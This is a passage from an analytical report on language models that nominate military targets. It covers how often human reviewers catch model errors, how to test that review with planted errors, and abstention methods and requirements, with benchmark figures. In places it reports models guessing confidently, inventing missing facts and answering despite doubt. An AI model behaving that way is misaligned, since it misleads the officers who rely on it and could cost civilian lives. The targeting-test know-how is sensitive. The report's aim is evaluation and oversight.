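Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is an error rate of 18%, but calculating the share of errors that crews missed would also require knowing how many false alarms they recognised and ignored. With so few engagements, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%.

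### Doctors and AI advice

Medical researchers have run more tests of this kind on working professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the most useful one for comparison, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

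| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often radiologists caught an error, meaning they gave the right rating despite a wrong suggestion. Even the most experienced group caught fewer than half of the errors. Some of the misses may have been the radiologists' own mistakes, since they also got about a fifth of the other cases wrong.

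Doctors were better at catching errors in automated readings of heart traces. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which implies a catch rate of about 75%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without help. Catch rates vary with the task, so using a rate from another field is risky.

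Some randomised trials of language models in medicine measure whether doctors do better with the model, not whether they catch its mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it, so those who had it evidently failed to use much of its good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from the same year in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

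If a model is more accurate than its reviewers, their corrections can make the results worse. In targeting, reviewers would mostly do this by rejecting lawful targets, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject nominations cannot add wrong ones. A reviewer can still cause deaths, however, by overruling a warning about civilians.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, also provides evidence that doctors did their own reasoning instead of copying the chatbot. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. However, this comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

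The medical results apply only partly to targeting. Doctors and intelligence analysts both apply expert judgement to incomplete evidence, often in a hurry. But a radiologist can see the whole image, while an analyst may lack the one report that would expose the mistake, or may be looking at something the enemy faked. Doctors also find out more often than armies do whether they were right. Both differences could make errors harder to catch in targeting. But several analysts and a lawyer may review a planned strike before the commander sees it, and the radiologists had no such team.

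### What changes the catch rate

Time pressure probably makes reviewers less likely to catch the model's errors, but Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment doesn't isolate its effect. In the harder rounds, people had less time and also saw less of the aircraft. They switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier rounds.

More nominations leave less time to review each one, and may also dull reviewers' attention when errors are rare. If 2% of nominations are wrong, an officer who reviews 24 a day will see a wrong one about every two days. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had 10 rounds and Holbrook's had 12, far too few to show how attentive people remain after weeks of correct nominations.

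Experience more than doubled the radiologists' catch rate, and military education may explain some of the cadets' advantage. But training can also do harm. The Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns, as Hawley quotes it, criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. Practising with a model can teach people its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Officers should therefore also practise without the model's advice.

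Explanations can make reviewers too trusting. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. If a model links each statement about a warehouse to a dated report, an officer can check each one in seconds. A fluent paragraph without links gives the officer a reason to agree but no quick way to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent, confident language of newer models increases automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

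Describing an adviser as well tested also makes people more likely to follow it. In the nine-country experiment, calling the AI extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. Cadets responded more strongly, switching 8.5% of the time when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but an inflated claim about a model could lower the catch rate. A confidence figure on each nomination, unlike a label for the whole adviser, could help officers decide where to spend their time, provided the model is well calibrated. If it isn't, officers will spend less time on the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

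Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Holbrook and colleagues also recommend trying this, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants decided first and still changed their answers in most cases where the machine disagreed. Those who kept their answers had been more confident in them (66% on average in the laboratory) than those who changed them (49%). Deciding first may therefore help only when reviewers have enough evidence to form a firm view.

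An officer who studies the raw reports from scratch also saves little time by using the model. A force could require this kind of review for a random tenth of nominations. It would also have to hide from the officer which buildings the model had nominated, for example by mixing in buildings that the model had passed over, because an officer who knows that the model nominated a building already knows what it recommends.

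A second reviewer helps more if the two reviewers miss different errors. Two officers who each catch 40% of errors independently would together catch 64%. But suppose half of the errors come from an outdated map that both officers use. If each officer catches none of those errors and 80% of the rest, each still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only 48%. The second officer should therefore use different sources and should not see the first one's decision. These figures are hypothetical, since none of the military experiments above tested a second reviewer.

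### Whether the results apply to trained staff

Targeting officers could fairly object that most of these participants were nothing like them. The Tomahawk students had about an hour and a half of training, Holbrook's participants could not examine any evidence, and no lives depended on what any of them decided. Targeting staff know the region and the weapons, can ask colleagues, and are accountable for their decisions. The results for cadets and experienced radiologists support the objection, since both groups resisted wrong advice better than less prepared people did.

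But experience and training didn't eliminate the problem. The most experienced radiologists still missed more than half of the errors, and the Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew as fully trained. In 2013, ten years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

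Although Patriot is old technology, Hawley argues in an essay for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, that its lessons about people still apply. He accepts that automation is improving, but says the role left to people can be hard to prepare for and perform.

The laboratory figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many errors targeting staff would catch, but a good reason not to assume a high catch rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A force can find out how many errors its officers would catch only by testing them on its own system.

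### A test with planted errors

Anyone approving a system could demand a test of whether human review catches the model's errors. Testers assemble realistic target nominations that they know to be right or wrong, and plant the wrong ones among the right ones. Officers who normally do the job review them all on their usual screens, at the speed and for the shift lengths expected in a war, without knowing how many are wrong. The testers then report the share of wrong nominations the officers caught, the share of correct ones they rejected, and the time they spent on each nomination.

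The planted errors should be ones the model has actually made. Officers will easily spot a warehouse with coordinates in the sea, so a test full of such errors would overstate how well they catch the model's real ones. The errors should also be of several kinds, because officers may catch nearly every wrong coordinate but almost no invented phone calls.

A comparison group should review the same cases without the model's recommendation. If that group rejects 85% of the wrong nominations and those who saw the recommendation reject 50%, the recommendation is probably misleading the officers who see it. If both groups reject 50%, the evidence in the folders is probably too thin, and training against automation bias won't fix that.

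The test needs a fair number of errors. If officers catch 45 out of 50, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. Testers should spread the errors over many officers, since showing all 50 to two people would mostly measure how good those two are.

Deciding how common the errors should be is harder. If 2% of nominations are wrong, as they might be in real use, testers need 2,500 nominations to include 50 errors. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 830 hours. Raising the share to 10% cuts this to about 170 hours, but officers who keep finding mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be in a war. A force could run the main test at 10% and a smaller one at 2% to see whether the catch rate drops.

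A military could keep planting errors after the system enters service. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. A military version would need a technical block to prevent any planted nomination from leading to an attack.

The Patriot case is a partial precedent. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). Scoring such exercises would measure the crews' catch rate. No armed force is known to have published a catch rate for officers who review a language model's nominations.

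The people approving the system should then combine the upper limit of the model's error rate with the lower limit of the share of errors that officers catch. Suppose tests find that 3% of a model's nominations are wrong, with an upper limit of 5%, and that officers catch 90% of the errors, with a lower limit of 78%. The best estimates imply that 0.3% of nominations are errors that officers miss, but the cautious limits imply 1.1%. A force that allows undetected errors in at most 1% of nominations would need a larger test, a better model or better review before it could rely on the system.

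## How a model can be made to abstain, and how well current models do it

Officers have fewer wrong nominations to catch if the model gives no assessment when it would probably be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction, an idea that *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) traces back 60 years.

A model abstains when the evidence or its confidence is too weak, whereas it refuses when its rules forbid a task, even if it could do the task well. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that counts only abstention. If refusals also counted, a model would get credit for caution when it had only refused to discuss violence.

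### Answering only above a cut-off

One way to make a model abstain is to give each case a confidence score and have the model answer only if the score reaches a cut-off. In a hypothetical test, a model judges whether each of 1,000 buildings is a lawful target.

| Confidence score | Buildings | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 500 | 3 |
| From 0.90 up to 0.99 | 300 | 15 |
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 52 |

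A higher cut-off lowers the error rate among answers, but it also lowers coverage, the fraction of cases the model answers.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 18 | 2.25% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 3 | 0.6% |

Moving the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 15 wrong answers and 285 right ones, so the force gives up 19 right answers for each error it avoids. Analysts then have to assess 500 buildings without the model's help, or leave them alone.

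The wrong answers here include lawful targets that the model called civilian, so these are not rates of wrong nominations.

For this purpose the score only has to rank the cases correctly. If the software reported 0.70 wherever it now reports 0.99, and lowered the other scores to match, the force could set the cut-off at 0.70 and get the same result.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", engineers can use the probability of "yes" as the score. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability depends on the wording as well as the facts. For example, a model might split a 90% probability between "rocket store" and "munitions depot", which makes each answer look doubtful even though both lead to the same conclusion.

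Training can also distort token probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, the probabilities it gave its answers matched how often those answers were correct fairly well. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the answers developers prefer.

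Engineers can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which works even if the supplier does not reveal token probabilities. According to research cited in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. But it tends to be too high, according to earlier work cited in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Moon also tested small open models with a prompt that set a minimum confidence for answering. The models answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the minimum than when it was below.

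Another source is agreement among repeated answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

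| Model | Coverage without the check | Coverage with it | Error rate among answers without the check | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 70% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 56% | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 54% | 45% | 37% |

The check helped every model, but even the best result left about one answer in eight wrong. It also eliminated some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of all the questions correctly without the check and 61% with it. Newer models have since replaced all four. Agreement does not protect against an error with a constant cause, since a model that reads an outdated map can give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

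The score can also come from a separate checking model, which reads the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is right. It costs less to have the same model check its own answer in a new conversation. Moon found that, for every 100 abstentions, this self-check would have thrown away about seven fewer correct answers than the models' own choices about when to abstain. That advantage is uncertain, because it varied with the model and the grading method. A checker that learned from similar data, or that reads the same intelligence folder, may accept the same mistakes.

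A checker might do better by examining the model's internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It found signs in their internal activity that a problem had no solution, even when the model went on to answer it. Using these signs requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not grant.

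These scores all depend on the material the model received. If the folder was missing the report that the rockets had left, all four methods could give the warehouse a high score.

### Calibration error

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, matters when a force treats the score as a probability, for instance when it requires at least 0.99 for each nomination.

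To calculate the calibration error, testers group cases by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the fraction of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose the average confidence in the three groups of buildings was 0.995, 0.96 and 0.80. The fractions right were 0.994, 0.95 and 0.74, so the calibration error is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.0155, or about 1.6 percentage points.

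More than three-quarters of this comes from the least confident group. A force that uses only answers with confidence above 0.99 should look at the gap in the most confident group, because an average over all cases could hide a serious problem there.

A model's scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help it decide when to abstain. If the model had given all 1,000 buildings a score of 0.93, its calibration error would be zero, because it got 930 of them right, but no cut-off could separate the 70 errors from the rest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats finding an informative score, calibrating it and applying a cut-off as three separate operations.

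Engineers can reduce calibration error by adjusting a model's confidence scores to fit past results, for example by turning every 0.99 into 0.95. The usual adjustments keep the answers in the same order of confidence, so they don't help the system tell good answers from bad ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* tested this on questions in African languages. Adjusting the scores for each language reduced calibration error, but it did not change the share of questions a model could answer while keeping to its English error rate. A force whose model does badly on Arabic reports should expect a similar result, in which better calibration warns officers about weak answers but does not improve them.

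### A cut-off with a guaranteed error rate

If testers choose the lowest cut-off at which the error rate in their sample meets the limit, the true error rate may still be above it. The sample may happen to contain unusually few errors, and the more cut-offs they try, the more likely it is that one meets the limit only by chance. The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv allows for both problems.

1. Collect cases with known answers that the model has not seen, drawn at random from the same population as future cases.
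2. Choose the maximum error rate among answers, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee turns out to be false.
3. Sort the cases by confidence score and try a cut-off in the middle.
4. Count the errors among the cases that the system would answer, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
5. If the upper limit is low enough, try a lower cut-off so that the system answers more. If it is too high, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time until there is nothing left to halve.

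The upper limit is the error rate b at which so few errors would be a rare stroke of luck. With n answered cases and e errors, b solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, δ is the acceptable chance of a false guarantee and k is the number of cut-offs tried. With no errors, one cut-off and δ at 5%, this reduces to the 3/n rule for clean test runs.

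A sample of 1,000 cases takes about ten halvings, so if δ is 5%, each cut-off has to pass at 0.5%. Suppose the force in the invented example has an error limit of 2.5%. The cut-off of 0.90 fails even though its measured error rate is 2.25%, because 18 errors in 800 cases give an upper limit of about 4%. The cut-off of 0.99 passes, because three errors in 500 cases give an upper limit of about 2.2%. The force can therefore have its guarantee at 50% coverage but not at 80%. If its error limit were 1%, no cut-off would pass and it would need a larger test, because even 500 answers without an error would leave an upper limit slightly above 1%.

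The method worked well on photographs. One image classifier got about 6.5% of small pictures in ten categories wrong. With a 1% limit on errors, it answered about 79% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, with at most one chance in 1,000 that the guarantee was false. However, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses. Five guesses would be of little use to a targeting officer who needs to know whether a building is a barracks.

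*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same logic to language models. Its method estimates the error rate at each cut-off, adds a margin for chance, and keeps the loosest cut-off that meets the limit.

Conformal methods instead guarantee that the system's set of possible answers contains the right one in at least, say, 95% of cases. The system can abstain whenever the set has more than one answer. Suppose testers know the use of 99 buildings, and a model gives each building a probability of being military and a probability of being civilian.

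1. For each building, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true label from 1. A large result means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Say it is 0.70.
3. For a new building, keep every label whose result would be 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new building an 85% probability of being military and a 15% probability of being civilian, only "military" stays in the set, so the system answers. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, both labels stay, so the system abstains.

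The 95% guarantee applies to all buildings, including those on which the system abstains. When it abstains, its set contains both labels and so always includes the right one, which means that all the errors are among its answers. If the system answers on 600 of 1,000 buildings and 50 of its sets are wrong, its error rate among answers is 8.3%, even though 95% of all its sets are correct. Conformal researchers call the 95% "coverage", a word also used for the fraction of cases a system answers. A force that buys a system with "95% conformal coverage" should ask which meaning the seller intends, and what the error rate among answers is.

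### When new cases differ from the old ones

All of these guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the calibration cases, which testers used to set the cut-off. Suppose the force takes its system, with the cut-off at 0.90, to another city where the model's reports are older. The buildings have the same spread of scores, but 15% of the answers between 0.90 and 0.99 are now wrong instead of 5%. The system makes 48 errors in 800 answers, or 6%, compared with 2.25% in the test. Coverage is still 80%, so officers would see no sign of the change.

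Moon found that even a mild change in the questions can matter. He set a cut-off using TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions, and applied it to another such collection, PopQA. With a required confidence of 0.75, the cut-off did worse than adding a line to the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply. Two sets of trivia questions are probably more alike than two cities at war, or the first and fifth months of a campaign.

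An enemy can also break the assumption on purpose, by planting the kind of evidence that produces a high score.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so errors can still cluster in one district or group, and abstention may make this worse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* cites earlier research in which letting a system abstain widened gaps in accuracy between groups. Testers can set a separate cut-off for each district or language, but each cut-off needs its own sample of several hundred cases.

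### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers haven't trained models to abstain well because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and an abstention earns none, so a model scores higher if it always guesses. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

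The effect can reverse a ranking of models. On the factual questions used in the 2026 experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns none. If the chance of being right is p, answering pays when

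p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.50, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.90 and 99 at 0.99. This is the same trade-off as in the cost-ratio formula, so a force that has chosen a threshold for nominations could also use it to score models.

Better scoring would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Their remedy is meant to make later training replace such guesses with abstentions.

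### Whether models follow a stated target

Kalai and colleagues gave the same four models a confidence target along with each question. The models abstained more as the target rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Moon looked more closely at 12 versions of four small open models. With a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.50 to 0.90 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the target.

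Without the line, the models were often inconsistent. Some declined a question at a low target and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. In the worst case, a model was similarly inconsistent on up to 40% of questions. Moon also ran a test in which the prompt gave the probability that an answer was correct, so the model only had to compare two numbers. The average score was 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target.

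The largest models may do much better, since those tested by Kalai and colleagues at least abstained more at higher targets. Even so, a force should not treat a high abstention rate as evidence that a model is applying its target. Adding a single line to the prompt moved Moon's models by 71 percentage points, and officers under pressure will not all write the same prompt. It is therefore safer to put the cut-off in ordinary software outside the model, where raising it can never produce more answers.

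Officers are also unlikely to type a confidence target with each question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore doesn't mention the penalty in its questions when it scores commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a target of 0.80. This measures how the products behave as sold. The test is also closer than a quiz to a targeting assistant's work, because the answers are supposed to come from a set of documents.

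### How often current models abstain

None of the tests in this section concerns targeting. In the broadest, *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others leave out a fact needed for the answer, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.

Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing context. The medical result is more worrying for targeting, because a target folder may also lack a crucial report. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and some of those models invented the missing facts or gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully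 written prompt helped. The software used to identify abstentions matched human judgments only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models tested are also now old.

Models also struggle to judge when to abstain if their evidence conflicts. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave ten models video, sound and text that contradicted one another. When all three conflicted, people abstained in about 98% of cases, and no model did so in more than 82%. When one source was still reliable, people almost never abstained, but models often did. Asking models to work step by step improved the results for eight of the ten. This is compatible with AbstentionBench, where the harm to abstention came from a kind of training, not from a prompt.

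The most recent figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds figures for OpenAI's November models.

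| Model, and how much effort it was set to use | Guessing rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 59% |

The rate can change with the settings. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its launch in October, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported results at high effort. The rate can also change quickly between versions. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its questions in October, so comparing those two figures with later ones doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse.

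A model that rarely guesses can still get a large share of its answers wrong. Suppose a tiny model like LFM3-1.7B answers 10 questions in 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 8% of the other 90, or about seven. Seven of its 17 answers are then wrong, or about 41%.

Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score on the test, is nearly the reverse. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. That implies it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of questions it fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining, is therefore about 57%, but only 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. The questions test what a model remembers, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often Fable would misjudge a warehouse from a folder of reports.

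*The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a model is worth consulting only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the confidence target. Fable answers 79 of every 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is about 87%. With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, and Fable would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. With a target of 0.90, each wrong answer loses 9 points, and it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A force would then do better without its answers, unless the stricter target led it to abstain more often.

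## Writing an abstention requirement and testing it

A force that wants a model to abstain when the evidence is weak needs a requirement that testers can check. The requirement should include numerical thresholds, the method for measuring whether the system meets them, and the consequences if it doesn't. A requirement such as "The system shall express appropriate uncertainty" is useless because any answer containing the word "possibly" would satisfy it.

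### A draft requirement

This illustrative draft covers a model that reads a folder of intelligence on a building and replies "lawful target", "not a lawful target" or "insufficient evidence". The percentages are placeholders for figures a minister would have to choose.

1. **Errors.** Fewer than 1% of the system's answers are wrong.
2. **Coverage.** The system answers at least 50% of cases drawn at random from realistic use.
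3. **Unanswerable cases.** The system abstains on at least 95% of cases that the folder can't settle, for each kind of gap in the evidence.
4. **Groups.** Fewer than 2% of answers are wrong for each kind of target and each kind of place. The force may not use the system for any group that fails.

Testers must show with 95% confidence that the system meets parts 1, 3 and 4, using the same model version, prompt and cut-off that the officers will use. If the system fails any of the first three parts, the force does not use it.

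Each part rules out a way of passing that the others would allow. Without a coverage minimum, a system could pass by answering only the 300 easiest of 2,000 cases and getting them all right. Without part 3, it could guess whenever a date was missing and still pass, as long as missing dates were rare in the random sample. Without part 4, good results in the countryside could hide bad ones in cities.

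### Working the test

Suppose the system answers 1,200 of 2,000 random cases and abstains on the other 800. Its coverage is 60%, which passes. The next step is to work out how many of the 1,200 answers may be wrong.

If the true error rate were exactly 1%, testers would expect 12 wrong answers. To conclude that the rate is lower, they need a result that a 1% system would achieve less than 5% of the time. The chance that such a system makes six errors or fewer is

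Σ (from j = 0 to 6) C(1200, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99¹²⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.045, or 4.5%.

For seven errors or fewer, the chance is 8.8%. Six wrong answers therefore pass and seven fail.

A system that makes seven errors in 1,200 fails the test, even though its observed error rate is only 0.58%. The test requires evidence that the true rate is below 1%, and seven errors are compatible with a rate of almost 1.1%. Developers can be confident of passing only if the true rate is well below 1%. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about 61% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.25% about 97% of the time.

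The six errors may also be unevenly spread.

| Group | Wrong answers | Rate shown with 95% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 6 of 1,200 | Below 1% | Pass |
| Countryside | 1 of 900 | Below 0.6% | Pass |
| Cities | 5 of 300 | Below 3.5% | Fail |

The force could use this system in the countryside but not in cities.

The error rate for nominations also needs to be measured separately. If only 120 of the 1,200 answers were "lawful target" and all six errors were among them, 5% of the nominations would be wrong. Showing that nominations meet the 2% limit would take at least 150 of them without an error, which would require about 2,500 random cases.

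These calculations assume independent cases and a cut-off that nobody adjusted after seeing the results.

### Cases that the evidence can't settle

A random sample may contain few folders with serious gaps, so testers have to build such folders themselves. They could prepare 100 cases for each of four kinds of gap, and pair each with a closely matched case that the system should be able to answer.

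| Gap | What the folder contains | What the twin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date imagery | The newest picture of a warehouse is three years old | A picture from last week that shows rockets |
| Contradictory reports | One informant reports rockets and an equally reliable one reports a clinic | Drone video that settles the matter |
| Missing verification date | An entry reads "confirmed military" with no date | Last week's date and the report behind the entry |
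| Changed use | Old records show a barracks, but a newer picture shows a dividing wall and a separate gate | A recent report that a school has opened behind the wall |

The right answer for the last twin is "not a lawful target". The school in Minab, which was once part of a naval compound, is the obvious model for such a case.

To pass, the system may answer at most one of the 100 unanswerable cases of each kind. If its true rate of answering such cases were 5%, it would answer no more than one about 3.7% of the time, and no more than two about 11.8% of the time. A system that abstains on 96 of the 100 therefore fails, even though 96% is above the minimum.

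The twins stop a system from passing by abstaining on everything. AbstentionBench uses the same idea. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that each of the benchmark's datasets mixes answerable and unanswerable prompts. It tested a model on 8,220 of these prompts, about 45% of them unanswerable.

AbstentionBench can't replace a military test, though. Kirichenko and colleagues use "stale" for questions about events after a model's training, while a targeting model has to detect that a photograph in the folder is old. Their category of underspecified context is closer to the targeting problem, because it covers questions that could be answered with more information. A model that abstains on such a case should be able to name the missing information, and the requirement could include this, so that an officer who reads "no picture since March" knows what to do next.

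Testers also have to decide what counts as abstaining. Under the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), an answer without any disclaimer about the model's limits is not an abstention, which leaves room to count an answer with a disclaimer as one. That would be far too lenient for targeting, because a page of arguments that a warehouse holds rockets could count as an abstention if it ended with a line expressing some doubt. A fixed reply is safer. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* learned to write "I don't know" in a set format, which software can detect by exact match.

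Two analysts who see only the folder should independently agree that it doesn't contain enough evidence to decide the case. They don't need to know what the building really was, so these cases are much easier to prepare than those for part 1.

benvanroo has proposed six tests for language models in targeting, and two of them fit here. One gives the model data with known stale entries and checks whether it flags them or writes over the gap. The other gives it incomplete or contradictory data and counts how often it presents an inference as fact. He also wants testers to measure how often models miss protected sites, compared with human reviewers under time pressure. His defence AI company, Legion Intelligence, rests on the idea that the lasting value lies in software that governs models, so he could profit if the Pentagon adopted such tests. He discloses this, and anyone can run the tests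 without buying his product.

His proposals have no pass marks or scoring rules, but these are easy to add. For stale data, testers can count the old entries that the model flags and the current ones that it flags by mistake. For unsupported inference, they can check whether each statement in a summary comes from a report in the folder. If two of the 20 statements in a summary have no source, the unsupported share is 10%. This check catches errors, such as an invented phone call, that a test of final answers can miss.

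### Abstention and refusal

A model that refuses is applying a rule, so its refusal gives no information about the evidence. If testers counted refusals as abstentions, a model could pass part 3 just because the word "rocket" triggers its safety filter.

ARMOR, the multiple-choice test of military rules, treats refusal as a failure. Johns and colleagues count a refusal whenever a model declines or gives any reply other than A, B or C. Refusals were rare, with a highest rate of 1.7% (nine of 519 questions), and most models refused no questions. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals in some models, and one model refused questions about the law of neutrality. Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter, because they tend to occur on high-consequence questions and leave an officer to proceed without help.

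This is a reasonable way to score ARMOR, since every question has an answer in the official texts, but it would be a bad way to score a targeting model, because some folders contain no answer. Johns and colleagues suggest using ARMOR as a gate for military purchases. A buyer who rejected every model that ever declined a question would favour models that always answer, and then have trouble finding one that abstains. The paper also suggests a better arrangement, in which a separate checker flags uncertainty and passes the case to a person.

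The requirement should therefore define refusal as a fourth reply, "not permitted", and require it to cite the applicable rule. A refusal on an unanswerable case would not count as an abstention. A refusal on an answerable case would count against coverage unless the cited rule forbids the task. An officer who asks for the best time to bomb a working hospital should get a refusal, however good the intelligence is.

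### Meeting the requirement on paper

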